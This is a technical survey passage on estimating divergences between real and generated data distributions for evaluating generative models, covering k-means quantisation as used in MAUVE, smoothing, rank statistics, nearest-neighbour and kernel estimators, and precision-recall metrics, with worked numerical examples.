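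Recent work often uses DINOv2 but does not rely on it alone. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) stresses that how well a metric agrees with people still depends strongly on the encoder. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FID, the DINOv2 distance, and CMMD, which applies maximum mean discrepancy to CLIP vectors. Its method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine settings and the best CMMD in eight. In the remaining setting, the generator was built on DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent check there.

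*GPIC* (2026) compared eight versions of DINOv2 on five generators and found that the distances changed with the network's size and design. The rankings of the generators mostly agreed, with a concordance of 0.795, where 1 would mean identical rankings. By default, *GPIC* uses ViT-L/14 without the extra "register" tokens that some versions have.

Any fixed encoder becomes less reliable once developers train generators to score well on it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) trained generators to reduce the Fréchet distance directly. The generators trained with newer encoders produced better images but had worse FIDs. In *AdvFD* (2026), a learned noise pattern added visible defects to images but improved their FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Part of the problem may be the Fréchet distance itself, which compares only means and covariances.

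### Checking an embedding

An evaluator can first compare two separate sets of real items, which shows what score a perfect model would get at that sample size. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, did this with 50 random splits, then replaced the human replies in one half with model replies. It kept each conversation entirely on one side of a split, so a model's reply was never compared with the human reply to the same message.

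The next step is to damage one of the real sets in a known way and see whether the score falls. He et al. count a measure as failing if the damaged texts do not score worse than the originals, or if the score does not keep falling as the damage increases. The damage should resemble the faults the evaluator wants to detect and appear at different positions in the item.

Loss of variety has to be tested separately. Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced a set of real web texts with copies of a single text. SOL rose sharply, as it should, but generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the generated texts are to another language model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9.

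A score can also fall because of a difference that the evaluator does not care about. When *GEMCo* split real messages into a shorter and a longer half, the MAUVE score between them was only 0.060. A model that wrote good replies of the wrong length could score very badly. Comparing real and generated items of similar length would show how much of the gap remains.

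## Estimating by sorting samples into cells

Once an embedding has turned every item into a vector, a simple way to estimate the density ratio is to divide the space of vectors into cells and count the real and generated items in each. If a cell holds 4 per cent of the real items and 2 per cent of the generated ones, the estimated ratio there is 2. This method, called quantisation, is the default way to compute the MAUVE score. Choosing the cells is difficult because large cells hide differences between P and Q, while small ones contain too few items for a reliable estimate.

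### The procedure

The version that Pillutla and colleagues use takes n real items, m generated items, a number of cells k and a smoothing constant b.

1. Embed all the items with the same network.
2. Pool the two sets of vectors and sort them into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts from k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. A cell is the region closer to one centre than to any other.
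3. Count the real and the generated items in each cell.
4. Add b to every count and divide by the new total. A cell with N real items gets an estimated probability of (N + b)/(n + kb) under P, and the same formula with m gives its probability under Q.
5. Compute both frontier coordinates, as sums over the k cells, for evenly spaced values of λ.
6. Summarise the curve. The MAUVE score is the area under its transformed version. The frontier integral has a direct formula in terms of the cell probabilities, so it does not need step 5.

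For text, the usual settings are 5,000 items from each source, k = 500 and b = 1/2. The two samples have to be clustered together, because otherwise the real and generated counts would refer to different cells.

Apart from the embedding, which takes one pass through the network for each item, k-means takes most of the computation. Its running time grows with Tknd, where T is the number of rounds and d is the length of a vector. With 10,000 pooled vectors of 1,000 numbers, 500 clusters and 100 rounds, it needs about 5 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which take seconds on a modern processor. The starting centres are random, so two runs on the same data can give different scores. Pillutla and colleagues therefore advise repeating the computation and considering the spread of the scores when comparing models.

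### Two opposing errors

The data-processing inequality applies to cells just as it does to embeddings, so grouping items can reduce the divergence between the true distributions but never increase it. Merging outcomes 3 and 4, for example, made the faulty four-outcome model look perfect. Grouping also loses information when the distributions are continuous. Let P and Q be normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. With two cells that meet at the midpoint, 0.5, P has probabilities of 0.691 and 0.309, and Q has the reverse. The KL divergence between the cell probabilities is 0.309 nats, while the true value is 0.5. Four cells, with boundaries at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, raise this to 0.435 nats.

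More cells help only if their boundaries are in the right places. Suppose every item has a second coordinate with the same distribution under P and Q. However many cells divide the space along that coordinate alone, they reveal none of the difference between P and Q.

Small samples usually have the opposite effect. The table gives the average estimate of the frontier integral for two extreme models, using 500 fixed cells. The first model is perfect, and both the data and its output are spread evenly over all the cells. The second is completely wrong, with the data spread evenly over half of the cells and its output over the other half.

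| Items from each source | Smoothing | Perfect model (true value 0) | Wrong model (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | 0.41 | 1 |
| 500 | b = 1/2 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | none | 0.03 | 1 |
| 5,000 | b = 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

Without smoothing, the perfect model scores 0.41 with 500 items, which is worse than the true value of 0.307 for a model whose output is half garbage. About 37 per cent of the cells contain no real items by chance, and many of these cells contain generated items.

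Djolonga and colleagues had already described both biases, but Pillutla and colleagues report that MAUVE scores from small samples tend to be too favourable and fall as the sample grows, and they recommend at least 1,000 items from each source. Smoothing can explain favourable scores for poor models, because with 500 items and 500 cells, a third of each smoothed total consists of added counts, which are the same for P and Q. But it cannot explain such scores for nearly perfect models, whose estimates in the table are too pessimistic even with smoothing. Another possible cause is that some evaluators use fewer cells when they have fewer items.

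### Sampling error and missing mass

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error of the frontier integral for k fixed cells and n items from each source. Whatever the cell probabilities are, the average error is at most a constant times

(√(k/n) + k/n) ln n.

The proof writes the frontier integral as a sum over cells of

ψ(p, q) = (p + q)/2 − (pq/(p − q)) ln(p/q),

where p and q are the cell's probabilities under P and Q. It then asks how much the sum changes when estimates replace the true values of p, and afterwards those of q. The function ψ becomes steep when p is close to zero, but its slope grows only like ln(1/p). This leaves two kinds of cell to consider.

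If a cell contains at least one real item, its estimated probability is at least 1/n. An error in p then changes ψ by at most about ln n times that error. The average error in p is at most √(p/n). Summed over all k cells, this bound is largest when the cells are equally likely, and it then equals √(k/n). Multiplying by ln n gives the first part of the bound on the estimate.

The other cells contain no real items, so their estimated probability is zero. Their total true probability is the missing mass. A cell with probability p stays empty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass. This is at most 1/n, because a cell with large p is rarely empty and one with small p adds little even when it is. The average missing mass is therefore at most k/n, and the steepness of ψ near zero again adds a factor of about ln n. With 500 equally likely cells, the missing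 mass averages 37 per cent for 500 items and 0.005 per cent for 5,000.

The same argument fails for KL(P‖Q) because its slope with respect to q is −p/q, whose magnitude grows much faster than a logarithm as q approaches zero.

Liu and colleagues also show that replacing a single item barely changes the estimated frontier integral. With 5,000 items from each source, the change is at most 0.004. Repeated samples therefore give similar estimates, but those estimates may all share the same bias. For example, the perfect model in the table would score close to 0.03 nearly every time, although its true value is 0.

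The bound describes how the error depends on k and n, but it is far too loose to use as a margin of error. With Liu and colleagues' constants, it is 7.5 for 500 cells and 5,000 items, although the frontier integral cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 70 million items from each source. In their experiments on small photographs and Wikipedia text, the measured error fell with n at nearly the predicted rate with 1,024 or 2,048 cells, and faster with 64 or 128.

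A sharper version of the bound uses the actual cell probabilities and is much smaller when a few cells hold most of the items. For 500 equally likely cells, the sum of √(p/n) is 22.4/√n. If the probabilities fall in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the sum is only 5.3/√n. Pillutla and colleagues cite this to justify using many cells on real data. The size of the improvement depends on how uneven the k-means clusters are.

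### The best possible cells

Grouping unlike items in the same cell causes quantisation error, which would remain even with unlimited samples. Liu and colleagues prove that for any distributions P and Q, some partition into k cells keeps the frontier integral's quantisation error below a constant divided by k.

Their construction groups points by density ratio r instead of position. The frontier integral is the average of f(r) over Q, where f falls from 1/2 at r = 0 to 0 at r = 1. For points with r at most 1, the construction divides the range from 0 to 1/2 into j equal steps and puts points in the same cell if their values of f(r) fall in the same step. The ratio for the whole cell is an average of the ratios inside it, so its value of f falls in that step too. Grouping therefore changes f(r) by at most 1/(2j) at any of these points. Points with r above 1 get another j cells in the same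 way, with P and Q swapped. This gives 2j cells and an error of at most 1/j, or 0.125 for 16 cells and 0.004 for 500.

The result holds in any number of dimensions, since two points can share a cell no matter how far apart they are. It does not extend to KL divergence, because the range of f would then be infinite and could not be divided into finitely many equal steps.

Building these cells requires the density ratio, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. The theorem shows that a good partition exists, but k-means groups vectors by distance and may not find it.

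Liu and colleagues measured how the choice of partition affects the error, using artificial distributions with 600 outcomes. The cells from the proof always had a smaller error than a greedy method that sorted the outcomes by their true ratio and repeatedly made the most useful split. Equal-sized groups of neighbouring outcomes did worst whenever the probabilities of either distribution were in no particular order. When both distributions were ordered, using more of these groups could increase the error.

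### Choosing the number of cells

Adding the two errors gives a bound for the whole procedure, up to constants, if the cells are as good as those in the proof:

(√(k/n) + k/n) ln n + 1/k.

The first part grows with k and the last part shrinks. Ignoring the logarithm, √(k/n) equals 1/k when k = n^(1/3), so a sample eight times as large justifies only twice as many cells. Pillutla and colleagues used far more cells than this in their own experiments:

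| Experiment | Items from each source | n^(1/3) | Cells used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 text | 5,000 | 17 | 500 |
| Faces, Inception features | 50,000 | 37 | 1,000 |
| Faces, DINOv2 features | 5,000 | 17 | 100 |

The theory does not determine the constant in front of n^(1/3), so these figures do not strictly contradict it. But using 500 cells for 5,000 texts would require a constant of about 30. With a constant of 1, 500 cells would require 125 million texts from each source.

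The rule did work in a test with k-means. Liu and colleagues drew samples from pairs of two-dimensional distributions, some normal and some with heavier tails, and compared numbers of cells proportional to n^(1/2), n^(1/3), n^(1/4) and n^(1/5). With 10,000 or more items, n^(1/3) was clearly the best choice. But the test used only two dimensions, where a few compact clusters can follow the density ratio quite well.

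Text embeddings have about a thousand dimensions, and much of the variation between vectors has nothing to do with whether a person wrote the text. Seventeen clusters of web pages would probably correspond to broad subjects such as sport or cookery. A model that wrote badly about the right subjects in the right proportions could then get an excellent score. Using 500 clusters makes the evaluator more likely to separate good writing from bad within a subject, but it also increases the sampling error.

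Sampling bias matters less for ranking models than for measuring how far each one is from the data, because much of the bias is common to all the models if they have the same number of items and cells. Pillutla and colleagues found that the ranking of GPT-2 systems was not very sensitive to the number of cells, k, and they advise against interpreting the absolute scores.

As an alternative to k-means, Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to compress the features to four or five dimensions and spread them evenly over a sphere while keeping neighbours together. They then divided the result with a regular grid. This makes the cells more equal in size, but the grid does not follow the density ratio either.

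### What smoothing changes

Suppose that ten real items and ten generated items fall into the four cells of the earlier example with counts of (5, 3, 2, 0) and (5, 3, 1, 1). These match the true probabilities exactly, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the fourth cell has no real items. Adding 1/2 to each count gives (5.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0.5) and (5.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5), each divided by 12. The first two cells cancel, which leaves

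KL(Q‖P) = (1.5/12) × [ln(1.5/2.5) + ln(1.5/0.5)] ≈ 0.073 nats.

With b = 1 the result is 0.041 nats. The true value is infinite, although both estimates look reasonable. With 1,000 items from each source in the same proportions, b = 1/2 gives 0.463 nats, and the estimate keeps growing as the sample grows. A smoothed KL divergence can therefore depend mainly on b and the sample size, and readers can't tell this from the number alone.

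The frontier integral is bounded, so smoothing distorts it less. Its true value in the example is 0.061, and the raw counts give exactly that. With ten items from each source, smoothing lowers the estimate to 0.022 for b = 1/2 and 0.013 for b = 1. With 1,000 items and b = 1/2, the estimate is 0.059.

Smoothing hurts here because the empty cell has zero probability under P. It helps when a cell is empty by chance, as with the perfect model and 500 items. The count is zero in both cases, so the best value of b depends on how many rare outcomes the distributions have.

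Smoothing removes the missing-mass term from the error bound, because no estimated probability is below b/(n + kb). But it adds another error by pulling every cell's estimated probability towards 1/k. When k is much larger than n, the bound without smoothing grows in proportion to k, while the smoothed bound grows only like log k. Both bounds then exceed the largest possible value of the frontier integral, so neither guarantees anything useful.

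Liu and colleagues compared raw frequencies with several alternatives, including the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator (b = 1/2), the Laplace estimator (b = 1) and a version of the Good-Turing estimator. Good-Turing uses the number of outcomes seen only once to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of outcomes not seen in the sample. If 200 of 5,000 items are alone in their cells, the usual Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 200/5,000, or 4 per cent.

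No method was best in every case. On artificial data with 1,000 outcomes, adding b = 1/2 to each count worked best when the two distributions were different and their probabilities fell slowly from the most common outcome to the rarest. When one distribution's probabilities fell quickly, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, adding a constant gave a much larger error than using raw frequencies. The rarest outcome in that distribution has a true probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, but with 1,000 items and b = 1/2, an outcome that never appears gets an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 500 times too high.

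On the real images and text, raw frequencies performed worst with 1,024 or 2,048 cells, and Good-Turing performed worst with 64 or 128 cells and a large sample. Adding 1 was the best method or close to it throughout. Liu and colleagues still suggest b = 1/2 as a rule of thumb, because it performs well with many cells and remains competitive with few.

### Empty cells in GPT-2 text

Pillutla and colleagues counted the empty cells in their text experiments, where 500 clusters and two sources gave 1,000 counts that could be zero. For unaltered and nucleus sampling, between 2.3 and 7.7 per cent of the counts were zero, and most systems had no more than about 5 per cent. For greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and tends to produce repetitive text, between 29 and 37 per cent were zero.

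These percentages understate how many clusters are affected. Since the clusters come from the pooled texts, each contains at least one text, so at most one of its two counts can be zero. If 37 per cent of the counts are zero, then about 75 per cent of the clusters contain texts from a single source.

| GPT-2 system | Clusters with one source only (of 500) | MAUVE, no smoothing | MAUVE, b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
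| Small, greedy | 373 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Medium, unaltered sampling | 77 | 0.373 | 0.446 |
| Small, unaltered sampling | 54 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| Extra-large, unaltered sampling | 28 | 0.882 | 0.908 |
| Extra-large, nucleus sampling | 23 | 0.940 | 0.955 |

Smoothing raised every score but left the ranking of the systems unchanged. Comparing smoothed scores with unsmoothed ones could still produce a wrong ranking. With nucleus sampling, for example, the large model scores 0.952 with smoothing, which is higher than the extra-large model's 0.940 without it. This could happen in practice because the original 2021 MAUVE paper did not use smoothing.

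The size of a one-sided cluster helps to show whether it reflects a real difference. If P and Q were identical and the clusters were fixed in advance, all the texts in a cluster of 20 would come from a single source about twice in a million cases, compared with a quarter of the time for a cluster of three. Many large one-sided clusters therefore suggest that the model differs from the data, while many tiny ones suggest that k is too high for the sample. Smoothing adds the same constant to large and tiny clusters.

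### Ranks along random projections

*Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (Stein and de Frutos, 2026) sorts items along a line and uses their ranks as cells, instead of clustering them. In one dimension, the method compares one real item with K generated items and counts how many of the generated items are no larger than the real one. This count, the rank, is a whole number from 0 to K. If P and Q are identical, all K + 1 ranks are equally likely. If real items tend to be smaller than generated ones, low ranks are more common. The rank-statistic divergence of order K is the f-divergence between the actual distribution of ranks and the uniform distribution.

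The evaluator can sort the generated sample and find the fraction u of it that lies at or below each real item, instead of drawing many groups of K items. The rank of that item then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in K tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability u. Averaging these distributions over the real items gives the estimated distribution of ranks. The ranks behave like K + 1 cells with blurred edges, all equally likely under Q. Only the order of the items matters, so doubling every value does not change the estimate.

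For the normal distributions with means 0 and 1, the true KL divergence is 0.5 nats. With K = 1, the single generated item is smaller than the real one with probability 0.240, so the ranks 0 and 1 have probabilities 0.760 and 0.240, and their KL divergence from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.142 nats. With K = 2, the probabilities are 0.634, 0.253 and 0.113, and the divergence is 0.215 nats. Stein and de Frutos prove that the value never falls as K increases and never exceeds the true f-divergence. The upper bound follows from the data-processing inequality, because the rank is a randomised summary of the item.

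This lower bound applies to the exact distribution of ranks. An estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true divergence, just as the perfect model's estimated frontier integral exceeds zero. The KL divergence between a distribution over K + 1 ranks and the uniform distribution is also at most ln(K + 1). This limit is about 4.6 nats for K = 100, and no practical K would let the method measure a gap of 50 nats. McAllester and Stratos's logarithmic limit on guaranteed lower bounds has a similar form.

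How fast the value approaches the true divergence depends on the density ratio. If the ratio is a smooth function of u and stays between two positive bounds, the remaining error for KL shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. For some smoother divergences, such as chi-squared, the error shrinks at a rate of 1/K. The two normal distributions do not meet these conditions because their ratio is unbounded.

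A larger K also weakens the guarantee against sampling error. For total variation without the usual factor of a half, which ranges from 0 to 2, the bound is 0.55 with K = 10 and 10,000 items from each source, and it grows in proportion to K + 1. The theorem does not cover KL, because u ln u becomes infinitely steep at zero. When the evaluator knows Q exactly, the data are one-dimensional, and both the ratio and f are smooth enough, Stein and de Frutos recommend a K between √n and n. For n = 10,000, that means 100 to 10,000 cells, far more than the 22 that n^(1/3) would give.

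Embeddings have many dimensions, so the evaluator projects all the vectors onto a random direction, computes the rank-statistic divergence, repeats this for many directions and averages the results. Each projection discards information, so the average remains below the true divergence even with unlimited samples and a very large K.

Random projections can greatly reduce the measured KL divergence. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction and means a distance μ apart. Their KL divergence is μ²/2, but a random projection onto a line divides the squared distance between the means by d on average, so the average KL divergence falls to μ²/(2d). For means 10 apart in 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.05 nats instead of 50. A low value from random projections is therefore weak evidence that a model is good.

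Stein and de Frutos tested the method against a neural network trained to estimate KL divergence, using a truncated normal distribution and a uniform one in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions. The rank estimates were closer to the true value and varied less, especially with small samples. But the coordinates in this test were independent, so the total KL divergence was the sum of the divergences along each axis. This let them add up the estimates for each axis instead of using random projections. Embedding coordinates are rarely independent, so the accuracy in this test may not carry over to text or images.

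## Estimating with nearest neighbours, kernels and fitted densities

Every item in a k-means cell gets the same estimated density ratio, even if the cell is large and the true ratio varies within it. Nearest-neighbour methods instead use a small region around each item, which is smaller where data are plentiful. Another approach is to fit a density to each sample and compare the fitted densities.

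### Counting neighbours

Noshad, Moon and colleagues (2017), in *Direct Estimation of Information Divergence Using Nearest Neighbor Ratios*, estimate the ratio by counting. For each generated item y, the evaluator finds the k nearest other items in the pooled sample. If N of them are real and M are generated, the estimated ratio is

r̂(y) = (m/n) × N/(M + 1).

The factor m/n corrects for unequal sample sizes, and the added 1 prevents division by zero. The estimated f-divergence is the average of f(r̂) over the generated items, or zero if that average is negative.

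Suppose the real items are at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.5 on a line, the generated items are at 3, 4.4, 5.1 and 6.9, and k = 3.

| Generated item | Three nearest items | Real, N | Generated, M | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5, 2.1, 4.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.4 | 5.1, 3.5, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5.1 | 4.4, 3.5, 6.9 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 6.9 | 5.1, 4.4, 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

The total variation estimate is the average of max(1 − r̂, 0), which is 0.5. For KL(P‖Q), the average of r̂ ln r̂ is −0.27, but KL divergence cannot be negative, so the estimate is set to zero.

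The KL estimate fails because no generated item lies near the real items at 0 and 1, where the ratio is highest. The true ratio averages 1 over Q if Q covers all the data, but these estimates average only 0.5. An average far from 1 is a warning sign, and it also makes the estimate depend on the choice of formula. The functions u ln u and u ln u − u + 1 define the same divergence, but the second gives an estimate of 0.23 nats here. If the two samples are completely separate, every r̂ is 0, and u ln u gives an estimate of zero, the same as for a perfect model.

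### Comparing distances

The other neighbour method visits the real items, so it cannot overlook the places where only real items occur. For each real item x, let ε be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real items, and ν the distance to its k-th nearest generated item. A ball of radius ε around x contains k of the other n − 1 real items. Dividing this share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of p(x):

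p̂(x) = k/((n − 1)cε^d),

where d is the number of dimensions and c is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In the same way, q̂(x) = k/(mcν^d). In the logarithm of p̂/q̂, both k and c cancel, which leaves

estimated KL(P‖Q) = the average over real items of d ln(ν/ε), plus ln(m/(n − 1)).

The same eight items with k = 1 give the following values:

| Real item | ε | ν | ln(ν/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
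| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.20 |
| 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −1.03 |

The logarithms average 0.14, and ln(4/3) adds 0.29, so the estimate is 0.43 nats.

The method works even with k = 1, although the density estimates then remain inaccurate however large the samples are. *Estimation of Information Theoretic Measures for Continuous Random Variables* (Pérez-Cruz, 2008) explains why. With large samples and k = 1, the ratio of the true density to its estimate follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the true density is. The errors in ln p̂ and ln q̂ therefore have the same known average, so their averages cancel when one logarithm is subtracted from the other. *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances* (2009) proves that the bias and mean squared error both go to zero, and finds that adapting k to the data speeds up this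 convergence.

The cancellation requires the nearest generated item to be close enough to x to reflect the density there. A second paper, Pérez-Cruz's *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimation of Continuous Distributions*, compared a broad two-dimensional normal distribution P with a narrower one, Q. The estimate of KL(Q‖P) converged quickly, but that of KL(P‖Q) was strongly biased because Q produced few items in some regions where P was dense. The bias can be very large. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means 10 apart on a line, 10,000 items from each source give an estimate of about 11 nats, while the true value is 50. For nearly every real item, the nearest generated item is about 6 units away, in the far tail of Q.

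In high dimensions the estimate can also be implausibly large, because the formula multiplies every log distance by the number of dimensions, d. Pérez-Cruz compared handwritten threes with twos as points in 784 dimensions, and the estimate levelled off near 260 nats, which Pérez-Cruz did not believe. Dividing by 784 shows that the nearest two was typically only 1.39 times as far from a three as the nearest other three was. If the images really varied in only 12 dimensions, the same distances would imply about 4 nats. The method was still good at detecting that the samples differed. Pérez-Cruz reports that, with five images of each digit, a test based on it was wrong 1 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for maximum mean discrepancy.

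Duplicates break the formula, because a distance of zero has no finite logarithm. *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models* (2024) therefore removes repeated items before using a less biased version of it. For each real item, this version takes the larger of the two nearest-neighbour distances and counts how many items from each source lie within it. Removing duplicates changes the distribution, though, and hides any repetition in the model's output. The ordinary bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling items with replacement, also creates duplicates. The documentation of *Package 'kldest'*, software for estimating KL divergence, therefore restricts its bootstrap function to kernel-based estimators.

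Anyone who implements the distance method should check which distance is in the numerator, because the second Pérez-Cruz paper prints the fraction as ε/ν instead of ν/ε, which reverses the sign of the main term. *Conditional Normalizing Flows for Forward and Backward Joint State and Parameter Estimation* (Lagunowich, Tong and Schiavazzi, 2026) repeats the inverted formula. The divergences it reports are all positive, so its code presumably uses the correct formula.

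### The effect of dimension

Noshad and colleagues prove a guarantee for the counting method. It assumes that both densities lie between two positive bounds, which also limits their ratio. The densities must also be Hölder-smooth, which means that for some constant H and some exponent γ between 0 and 1,

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ H × (distance between x and y)^γ,

and likewise for q. A larger γ allows less abrupt changes over short distances. The function f must also have a bounded slope over the possible range of ratios. For samples of similar size, the bias is then at most of order

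(k/n)^(γ/d) + 1/k.

The first term comes from treating the density as constant across the neighbourhood. A region that contains k of n items has a probability of roughly k/n and a volume of the same order. Its radius is therefore of order (k/n)^(1/d), and the density can change by that radius to the power γ. The second term comes from the small number of neighbours in each count. The variance is of order 1/n and does not depend on k in this bound.

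The two terms are equal when k = n^(γ/(d+γ)), and each is then n^(−γ/(d+γ)). The squared error shrinks as n^(−2γ/(d+γ)). The table uses γ = 1 and sets the unknown constants to 1.

| Dimensions | Best k for 5,000 items | Each term for 5,000 items | Items needed to reduce each term to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 0.06 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.24 | 1 million |
| 10 | 2 | 0.46 | 10¹¹ |
| 50 | 1 | 0.85 | 10⁵¹ |

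Nearest neighbours stop being close as the dimension grows. For a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 samples is typically about 0.02 away from a new item. In 100 dimensions it is about 11 away, which is not much closer than an average sample, at about 14.

The distance method has the same difficulty. For n items in d dimensions, *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* bounds the method's bias by a constant times n^(−2/(d+2)) ln n when the distributions are smooth and have tails like those of a normal distribution. Without the constant and the logarithm, this is 0.01 for 5,000 items in two dimensions and 0.72 in 50. The paper also proves that no method's error can shrink much faster without stronger assumptions.

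Under stronger assumptions, Noshad and colleagues achieve a mean squared error that falls as 1/n in any dimension. They combine estimates with several values of k, using weights that cancel the main bias terms. The densities must have at least d continuous derivatives, all of which vanish at the boundary of the support, and nobody can check this from samples when d is 1,000.

Text and image embeddings usually have between 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions. Pillutla and colleagues found that the counting method worked only after they reduced the vectors to fewer than 50 dimensions. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the pooled vectors vary most. The limit of 50 comes from experiments, and the table shows that the guarantee is useless at far fewer dimensions. The method probably works on the reduced vectors because most of their variation lies along a few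 directions. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) likewise recommends neighbour methods for moderate dimensions.

The reduction can also remove the difference that the evaluator wants to measure, for example when a model's fault appears only in a direction with little variation. The guarantee also requires densities, which embedded texts may not have, so Pillutla and colleagues analyse a version with Gaussian noise added to every vector. Noise can only reduce the true divergence. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 apart, adding noise with variance 1 reduces the KL divergence from 0.5 to 0.25 nats.

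### Precision and recall from neighbourhood balls

"Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models" (2019) uses neighbours to estimate supports instead of ratios. The evaluator draws a ball around each real item, whose radius is the distance to that item's k-th nearest real neighbour. The union of these balls estimates the support of P, and precision is the share of generated items inside it. Recall is the share of real items inside the union of balls drawn the same way around generated items.

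With k = 1, the balls around the real items at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.5 together cover the line from −1 to 4.9. The generated items at 3 and 4.4 are inside and those at 5.1 and 6.9 are outside, so precision is 0.5. Recall is also 0.5. A single outlier can greatly change precision. If the sample also contained a real item at 20, its nearest real neighbour would be 16.5 away, so its ball would cover the line from 3.5 to 36.5 and precision would rise to 1.

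Even a perfect estimate of the two supports would reveal little, as the example of random noise and a dog photograph showed. Djolonga and colleagues give another pair of clearly different distributions that would have almost perfect precision and recall.

For two normal distributions with equal variance, the estimates fall as the means separate, although the true values stay at 1. Researchers have presented this fall as evidence that the method works. Sykes and colleagues argue that two faults offset each other, since the target quantity doesn't reflect the shift in means and the estimator doesn't measure that quantity accurately.

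They also interpret the number of real balls that contain a point z as a rough estimate of p(z), with wide balls where data are sparse and narrow ones where they are dense. Precision uses only whether this count is above zero. Comparing the count with the number of generated balls that contain z gives a rule for classifying z as real or generated, and varying the rule's threshold produces a precision-recall curve.

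This interpretation led to two improvements. The evaluator should build the balls from one part of each sample and test them on another, because reusing the same items biases the results downward. The number of neighbours k should also grow with the sample size, which reduces the influence of outliers.

Density and Coverage are two scores from an earlier attempt to reduce the effect of outliers. Density is the average number of real balls that contain a generated item, divided by k. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated item. In the example without the outlier, Density is 0.75 and Coverage is 0.5.

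*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2024) shows that Density estimates the average of q/p over real data. That average is 1 for every model whose output stays within the support of P, however badly the model distributes it there. As the samples and k grow, Density therefore approaches 1 for both good and bad models. Fox and colleagues consider it usable for comparing models at a fixed sample size, but unreliable with very large samples.

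Coverage estimates a more informative quantity. With equal sample sizes, this is roughly the share of real items for which q/p is at least 1/k. That share is 1 minus the coverage profile of Chen and colleagues at N = k, so Coverage is also sensitive to small changes near the threshold. Because k sets the threshold, changing it affects what Coverage measures as well as how noisy it is.

Fox and colleagues propose three scores based on the logarithms of neighbour distances. The first measures unrealistic output, the second missing kinds of item, and the third lack of variety within a kind, such as when every sports car a model produces looks average. Neither precision nor recall distinguishes this last failure from other failures of variety.

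### Kernel density estimates

With Gaussian bumps of width h, kernel density estimation, also known as the Parzen-window method, gives the model density as

q̂(x) = the average over generated items y of (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. The evaluator can estimate p in the same way and average f(p̂/q̂) over the generated items. In the version described by Pillutla and colleagues, the estimate of q at a generated item leaves out that item's own bump. This matters greatly in high dimensions. With h = 1 and the nearest other sample 11 units away, an item's own bump is about 10²⁶ times higher at that item than its neighbour's bump is.

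Some smoothing is necessary because the KL divergence between a finite set of points and a continuous distribution is infinite in both directions, even if the points were sampled from that distribution. KL(P‖Q) can be finite only if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, that every set with zero probability under Q must also have zero probability under P. A finite set of points has zero volume, so it has probability 0 under the continuous distribution but probability 1 under the distribution of the sample. These probabilities are reversed for the rest of the space, so neither distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

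Smoothing makes the divergence finite, but the result describes the blurred samples and depends on the kernel width h. Suppose real data follow a standard normal distribution on a line and the model always outputs 0, so the true KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Replacing the model's output with a normal distribution centred at 0 with standard deviation h gives KL(P‖Q) = ln h + 1/(2h²) − 1/2, which is 47.2 nats for h = 0.1, zero for h = 1 and 0.32 nats for h = 2.

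With h = 1, the useless model in this example gets the best possible log-likelihood in any number of dimensions, because its single bump has the same density as the real data. A perfect model scores lower, because bumps of width 1 spread its output to a variance of 2. On average it loses at least 0.097 nats per dimension, or 9.7 nats in 100 dimensions, however many samples the evaluator draws.

In one or two dimensions, the evaluator could avoid most of this loss with narrower bumps and more samples. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 samples is about 11 away from a new item, so bumps much narrower than 1 give new items almost no density. The useless model still scores higher when h is chosen to maximise the likelihood of held-out data. Kernel estimates can therefore give a model a high score for producing a few central items that look right after blurring. Misranking also happens in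 practice. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with autoencoders, kernel density estimation put the two models in the wrong order.

### Gaussian fits and the Fréchet distance

Fitting a normal distribution to each sample requires only a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of features varies together. The KL divergence between the two fits then has an exact formula. On a line, with means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

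KL = ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²)/(2σ_Q²) − 1/2.

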